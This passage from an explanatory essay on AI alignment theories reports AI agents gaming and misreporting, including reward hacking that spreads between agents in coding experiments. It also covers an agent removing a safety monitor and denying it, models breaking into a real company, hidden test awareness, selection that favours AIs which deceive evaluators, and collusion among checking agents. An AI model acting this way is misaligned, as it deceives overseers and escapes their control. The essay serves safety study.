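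They advise studying institutions. They compare training on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, which they think cannot scale to billions of agents. A courtroom works, they argue, because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, regardless of who fills them. They suggest, for example, that a labour department's AI could audit companies' hiring algorithms. Defined roles help, but a court also needs judges who refuse bribes, so researchers would still have to investigate what each agent does when nobody checks.

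### How cheating spread between agents

Experiments can measure how much an agent's behaviour depends on the group around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. They used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The first 14 used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

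Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

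Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33 per cent of agents in teams in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a line, given only to the teams, that said a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when they received that line, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

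Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in view:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating therefore does not necessarily spread through a group, and whether it does depends heavily on the model.

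Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early enough. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82 per cent did if the cheat was already marked as accepted.

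Vaid favours the explanation that models treat the acceptance of an earlier cheat as permission to cheat. A second explanation is that the record shows them a method that passes, which is useful when every honest program fails. Models also copy rejected cheats, which supports the second explanation, because a model that only sought its grader's approval would have little reason to do so. The strong effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and both probably contribute.

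Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were also more likely to cheat on a second problem whose record was empty. When the same conversation continued, 70 per cent of them cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect depended on continuing the same conversation.

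Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and no entry carried an "accepted" label. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, the share that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12 per cent instead of 30.

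All of this spread occurred on one programming problem. None of the 3,055 agents in networks that worked on a second problem cheated, so whether a cheat spreads through a large network evidently depends on the task as well as the agents.

### What an analysis of each agent alone would miss

The models' weights did not change during these experiments, and every agent's instructions included the rule against cheating. Someone who knew how OpenAI had rewarded Luna in training, and that it cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone, would have expected about 18 cheats from 256 agents. They would have had no basis for predicting that one accepted cheat could lead nearly a whole team to cheat.

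Even so, the tendency to copy belongs to each agent. An agent's policy responds to its situation, which includes its teammates' code. In many of the experiments, Vaid measured the tendency by showing agents a record prepared in advance. A tester can do this without running a swarm, but it is hard to know which records a real swarm would produce.

Two models that each cheat 2 per cent of the time when alone would get the same score in tests of lone agents, but cheating could spread much further in a network of one model than in a network of the other. In a network of 256 agents with six neighbours each, about five agents of either model start to cheat. If a cheat leads each neighbour to cheat with a probability of 10 per cent, it causes 0.6 new cheats on average, and cheating stops after about $5/(1-0.6) \approx 13$ cheats in total. If the probability is 30 per cent, each cheat causes 1.8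 more on average, and cheating grows until few honest neighbours remain.

Similar things have happened outside Vaid's experiments. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent in a mathematical research swarm found a way to make the checker accept false proofs, and the platform automatically added accepted proofs to a library where other agents looked for good techniques. The spread is harder to measure in such cases. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up bad behaviour from a message board, but notes that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

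### Selection among AIs that design their successors

A trait can also spread because the systems that have it leave more successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a population in which each AI designs its descendants and people decide how much computing power each line receives. Genetic mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI might design something quite unlike itself. Harris therefore represents possible designs as an endlessly branching tree. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ at generation $t$, then

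$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

where $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that $m$ designs $n$ as its successor. The fitness $f_m$ is the computing power that people give to $m$'s descendants.

Average fitness need not rise, since an AI might design a worse successor, which might design a worse one still. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes further copies of itself.

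High fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to the systems that are truly useful. Suppose that fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and another from skill at deceiving evaluators:

$$f = f_{\text{capability}} + f_{\text{deception}}$$

Harris proves that if the two traits evolve independently, selection pushes both towards their maximum. For example, suppose an honest line of AIs has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceptive line gains 3 more by fooling its evaluators. If both lines copy themselves exactly, the deceptive one grows 1.3 times as fast. If it starts with one AI for every thousand honest ones, it is in the majority after 27 generations.

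This model doesn't require any AI to want to spread or any person to want deception. Heylighen thought that selection was safe while people controlled which systems got copied. In the model, people keep that control throughout, but deception still spreads because they can be fooled.

The result depends on deception not reducing capability. If deceiving people lowered the second line's capability by 4 points, its fitness would be 9 and it would die out. Fitness and usefulness can also differ without deception. If one bad program is enough to cause a catastrophe, high average fitness provides little assurance of safety, because a population in which nearly every program is excellent can still contain a few bad ones.

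Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, although Harris accepts that reward hacking would remain. Vaid's results show how serious reward hacking could be. The automatic check accepted cheats because they passed the faulty test, while the AI reviewer, which read the code, rejected all but one. If a test has a flaw that agents can find, careful judgement may be a safer basis for selection. Harris's model also omits communication between AIs, so it can't represent the copying that Vaid observed, or an alliance between lines.

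### When a group acts like one agent

People who analyse AI as an optimiser can reply that a group may itself be an agent, and their opponents largely agree. Tomašev and colleagues expect some AI agents to form groups that, like companies, have aims their members lack. Evans and colleagues note that a corporation acts with an agency that no member fully controls. A rival can better predict a company's next move by asking what the company is trying to achieve, such as a larger market share, even if few employees care about that aim.

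The economist John Harsanyi gave this idea a mathematical form in 1955. Suppose that every member's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity: it is indifferent when all its members are, and it prefers an option that some members prefer and none opposes. Then the group's utility function, apart from an added constant, must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

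$$U_{\text{group}} = \sum_i w_i\, U_i$$

John and David's pizza agreement illustrated a closely related result about what a group does. If the members can randomise between plans and never pass up a change that would benefit them all, their choice maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities. With two members, each plan can be plotted as a point, with one member's expected utility on each axis. Randomising fills in the straight lines between points, so the region of possible results has no dents. A group that passes up no mutual gain is on the outer edge of this region, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

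Many groups end up with an outcome that could be improved for some members without making any worse off. Suppose two firms each have an AI agent that can test its software carefully or rush it out. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush. If we add their payoffs using any weights that sum to 1, the total is 1 when both rush and 3 when both test. The pair's choices therefore don't maximise any such weighted sum, which supports Drexler's view that a system of rational agents need not maximise anything.

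If the two agents could make a binding agreement, both would test carefully, and a single utility function would again describe them. Better coordination would prevent some races and price spirals. But it would also weaken Drexler's safeguard, because proposers and critics that coordinated perfectly could agree to approve each other's work and share the rewards. The weighted sum covers only the group's members, so a group of AIs could use every opportunity for mutual gain and give no weight to the people its actions affect.

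Both mathematical results assume that the members agree about probabilities. Suppose one trading agent thinks copper has an 80 per cent chance of rising tomorrow and another thinks the chance is 20 per cent. If they bet 10 euros on it, each expects to gain 6 euros. But one agent's gain is the other's loss, so a unified maximiser that weights them equally would assign the bet zero value whatever probability it used, even though both members want to make it.

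Copies of one model that pool everything they have seen should come much closer to sharing beliefs than a company's staff do. Tomašev and colleagues count using copies as an advantage because it reduces conflict within the group. Using copies also makes the group more likely to act as a single agent, even when its members are supposed to be checking one another.

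## What each view implies for safety research

Anyone who builds or checks an advanced AI system has to decide what to write down for it, what result to count as success, and what evidence to trust. The three positions give different advice:

| Advanced AI is mainly | What to specify | What counts as alignment | What research can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimiser | A reward or utility function, or a way to learn one | Its objective matches what people want | Proofs about what an objective leads to |
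| A self-organising process | Starting conditions, and ways for people to stay involved | People and AI keep influencing each other as both change | No lasting guarantees |
| A product of its training | Rewards, instructions and training situations together | It behaves safely in the situations it meets | Experiments on what training produces |

### What developers now write

People who see AI as an optimiser focus on the objective. Byrnes wants to design better reward functions, and Russell wants machines that learn the objective from people. Turner sees the reward as one choice among several, so he thinks developers should plan the whole course of training. Goertzel expects goals written at the start to do little more than get a system going.

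The companies behind the leading language models instead publish long documents in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, because models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

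The Model Spec also ranks instructions by their source. Root-level rules come only from the document itself, and neither developers nor users can override them. Most other rules are defaults that developers or users can change. On a strict reading, this ranking is a lexicographic order, so no benefit to a user can outweigh a root-level rule, and no single reward function can represent the ranking.

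Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against models following instructions only literally, which repeats the King Midas problem, and against models privately deciding what people "really" want, which takes the decision away from them. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision not to send it.

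Another passage requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This seems to address the kind of reasoning in Anthropic's hacking incidents, where Claude models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. This matters because the models in those incidents broke into a real company to try to complete the task. A model could justify such a break-in by calling it a direct effect and concluding that the rule didn't apply.

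Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude’s Constitution* is written mainly for Claude and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises explaining the reasons for each intention. The constitution's primary author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, gives a similar account in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, an interview with Valentine (2026). Askell wants Claude to use good judgement in difficult cases, but also to be very responsive to human oversight for now. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and the constitution as placing more emphasis on character.

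### How a text enters training

A document can change a model's weights only by way of training data and scores. There are three main routes:

1. The developer trains the model to predict documents that contain or discuss the text. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a version called model spec midtraining, which improved how models generalised from the alignment training that followed.
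2. An AI model with the text in its prompt writes or corrects answers. The developer then fine-tunes on those answers with the text removed.
3. A grader compares answers in the light of the text, and reinforcement learning makes the preferred kind more probable.

Suppose a user asks a model to free up space on a computer. One answer deletes the oldest folders, and another lists them and asks before deleting anything. The grader gives the first answer 0 and the second 1. From these scores alone, the model might learn never to delete folders, to ask about everything, or to check before doing something it can't undo. It is more likely to learn the last of these if it has already trained on a document that explains why irreversible actions need care.

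A written document such as OpenAI's Model Spec is not a reward function, because it assigns no numbers. A grader has to interpret it, and two graders who read it differently will produce two different reward functions. But it is still a specification, because it rules out some actions, sets whose instructions take priority, and gives outsiders a standard to compare with a model's behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The conflict with honesty and transparency is clear without a formula. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

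The first route is uncomfortably similar to the way Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs in OpenAI's o3. The late version of o3 often used those beliefs to score well with its grader. A model could therefore learn a constitution thoroughly and treat it as a guide to how its answers will be scored.

Mowshowitz also complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer. A model can't learn from those examples what to do when the considerations conflict. CoinRun's training levels had the same fault, since an agent could succeed either by seeking the coin or by going right. The most useful examples in such a document would be ones where helpfulness and caution support different answers.

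### Correct objectives and safe dispositions

If an advanced AI is an optimiser, alignment means its objective matches what people want. The right measure of alignment is then Everitt and Hutter's, the average gap between the AI's utility function and people's.

Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, defends a different standard in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that training may give AI systems a tangle of strange, inhuman drives. He also agrees that this would be a serious problem in a system that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could, where even fairly human motives with small flaws might be fatal. But he argues that developers don't need to build such a system, only one that follows instructions safely.

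For that purpose, the most important motives are those that make a system reject opportunities to go rogue, for example by copying itself to an outside computer. These motives concern actions, so the system doesn't have to share people's hopes for the distant future. It only has to reject such opportunities on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, and its reasons can differ from a human's. Carlsmith compares such a system to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

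This standard is more forgiving about motives than about behaviour. If a system meets $n$ opportunities to do something catastrophic and takes each with an independent probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If an AI has 10,000 opportunities to cause a catastrophe, a failure rate of one in 10,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, and a rate of one in a million gives about a 1 per cent chance. An image classifier can be useful with a much higher error rate because a single mistake rarely does serious harm. Carlsmith's comparison therefore supports the idea that strange motives can generalise well, but it doesn't show that they generalise well enough to avoid catastrophe.

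Carlsmith acknowledges other weaknesses in his argument. A system with even a modest long-term goal may look for the most effective plan that its scruples don't forbid, which researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. For example, a system that won't disable its off switch might persuade the person in charge never to press it. The Model Spec now tells models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, but that instruction helps only if the model recognises that a plan is indirect. Strange motives are also harder to predict in new situations, and Carlsmith's argument offers no extra protection against a system that fakes good behaviour during training.

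*The Problem* (2024), a statement by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, makes the opposing case. It claims that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very probably be goal-oriented, that its goals will very probably be wrong, that building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

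MIRI and Carlsmith disagree about the second claim. MIRI holds that solving hard problems over long periods is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. On this view, a system that can run a ten-year research programme has to notice obstacles and find ways round them, and a rule against certain actions is one more obstacle. Carlsmith's position requires that a system can have this skill without wanting any particular future. A human lawyer can work ingeniously for a client for years and still refuse to bribe the judge, so sustained problem-solving and respect for rules can coexist in people. Nobody knows whether they can coexist in a system far more capable than everyone who might catch it breaking the rules.

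Carlsmith and MIRI also differ about timing. Carlsmith's case is strongest for systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people make the next generation safe. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to refuse power. MIRI doubts that the intermediate period will last long, and points out that AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to beating every human player in three days.

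Fast progress is easier in Go because every game has a definite winner. Alignment research has no such score, but that also makes it harder for intermediate systems to do the work Carlsmith wants from them. They may improve quickly at writing software, which tests can check, but slowly at judging whether another AI has good motives. The period may also have begun already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

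### Goertzel's continuing process

Goertzel thinks researchers should not aim for a correct objective, even if someone could find one, because a mind that kept it forever could not grow. He wants people to take part in the development of open-ended minds and give them a good start. He advises raising early systems through long and friendly contact with people, keeping people closely involved while the systems begin to improve themselves, and developing AI in the open. He opposes leaving AI development to a small approved group because that would expose the systems to too few kinds of people and values.

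Parts of this advice no longer look unusual. Askell says developers should at least teach models to be good the way people teach each other, and Anthropic credits several Claude models with contributing to the constitution. A model that helps write the document used to train its successors is taking part in something like the process Weinbaum and Veitas describe, although Anthropic has the final say.

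People could not easily tell when they had failed to meet Goertzel's standard, because a process in which AI systems gradually came to ignore everyone would still be open-ended. To count as alignment, such a process would need at least one fixed condition, such as people's continued ability to change what the systems do. Developers would have to specify that condition to guarantee it, and a system free to revise all its goals could drop it.

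One can accept his advice about upbringing without accepting his view of goals. If training shapes dispositions, long and varied contact with people could be good training, but if the system is an optimiser that has learned to please its teachers, years of friendly contact might only make it better at pleasing them.

### What researchers can check now

The optimiser view offers hope of proofs that apply to a machine however capable it becomes, such as the result on when a machine will leave its off switch alone. But developers can't yet write a utility function into a language model, or inspect a trained model to confirm that it has one. Proofs about an objective will be of limited use for such models until developers can do one or the other.

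Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might eventually provide the missing step. Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain fully how models work by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors.

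Another reason for the change of direction was urgency, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the model's words will miss more. People investigating incidents also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

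*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translators, which consists of two language models. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and writes a description of them. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to rebuild them accurately. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

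The translator's reward is a proxy. It favours descriptions that help to rebuild the numbers, but does not require them to be true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a code that people cannot read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training and confirmed their main findings by other methods, so the proxy seems to have worked reasonably well so far. Lindsey still considers such tools too unreliable to be a main line of defence.

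Other researchers are more hopeful about the older project. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. This is encouraging, but finding a goal is harder than understanding neurons. A goal is a pattern in how a model chooses among plans, and someone could know what every neuron contributes without seeing that pattern.

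For now, developers have to argue for safety from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of the summer, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across most situations would probably have been noticed. The evidence for the last claim comes from experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour.

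Four kinds of evidence prove less if they could all mislead for the same reason. Suppose a model is severely misaligned, and each kind of evidence has a 30 per cent chance of looking reassuring anyway. If the four are independent, all of them will look reassuring 0.8 per cent of the time. A 10 per cent chance of a common cause that defeats all four, such as an unnoticed ability to hide misalignment whenever anyone looks for it, raises that to about 11 per cent. The report lists undetected awareness of testing among its limitations.

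Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

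Reviewers can check what a model can do, how it behaved in known incidents, and how well the monitoring works, but they can't yet check that it has no harmful goal. An assurance based on a model's limited ability also stops holding as the company succeeds in making its models more capable.

Weinbaum, Veitas and Goertzel would expect every safety assurance to become outdated, because a self-organising system can change fundamentally after it is examined. Aviation authorities deal with a milder form of this problem by inspecting aircraft repeatedly. Repeated inspection could work for AI too, if each round finishes before the system has changed much and the system can't influence the inspectors. Both conditions become hard to meet if AI systems begin to design their successors quickly.

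MIRI is also pessimistic about present methods, but draws the opposite practical conclusion. Goertzel thinks people should join in because no one can guarantee the result, while MIRI thinks they should not build superintelligence without a far better understanding of how to make it safe. Goertzel's advice makes sense if most paths AI might take leave people reasonably well off. Otherwise MIRI's does, so the lack of a guarantee isn't enough to choose between them.

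### The work that each position puts at risk

If advanced AI systems never optimise a stable objective, much of the search for a utility function that is safe to maximise will have been wasted, as will many of the proofs about what agents with a given utility function would do. Research on better rewards would keep most of its value, because a flawed reward still trains bad behaviour into a system that doesn't pursue reward. Limits on how strongly training pushes towards a proxy would remain useful for the same reason.

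The view that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal could be wrong in two ways. Capable models might pursue reward after all, or they might acquire some other fixed goal and remove the habits that interfere with it. In either case, developers would have wasted much of their work on character, explanations and well-chosen examples. A model would use a constitution to predict its graders if it sought reward, or its overseers if it had another fixed goal. Experiments that compare how a model behaves for different authorities would still be worthwhile, because they are how anyone would discover that the view was wrong.

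If intelligence doesn't need to keep revising its goals, Goertzel's effort to design conditions for open-ended growth would lose most of its purpose, as would measures of self-organisation such as the one Weinbaum and Veitas sketched. Work on overseeing populations of AI systems would still be useful, because cheating can spread between agents whose goals never change. The more serious problem would be that a developer who declined to specify an objective, expecting the system to outgrow it, would have released a system that kept whatever goal it happened to start with.
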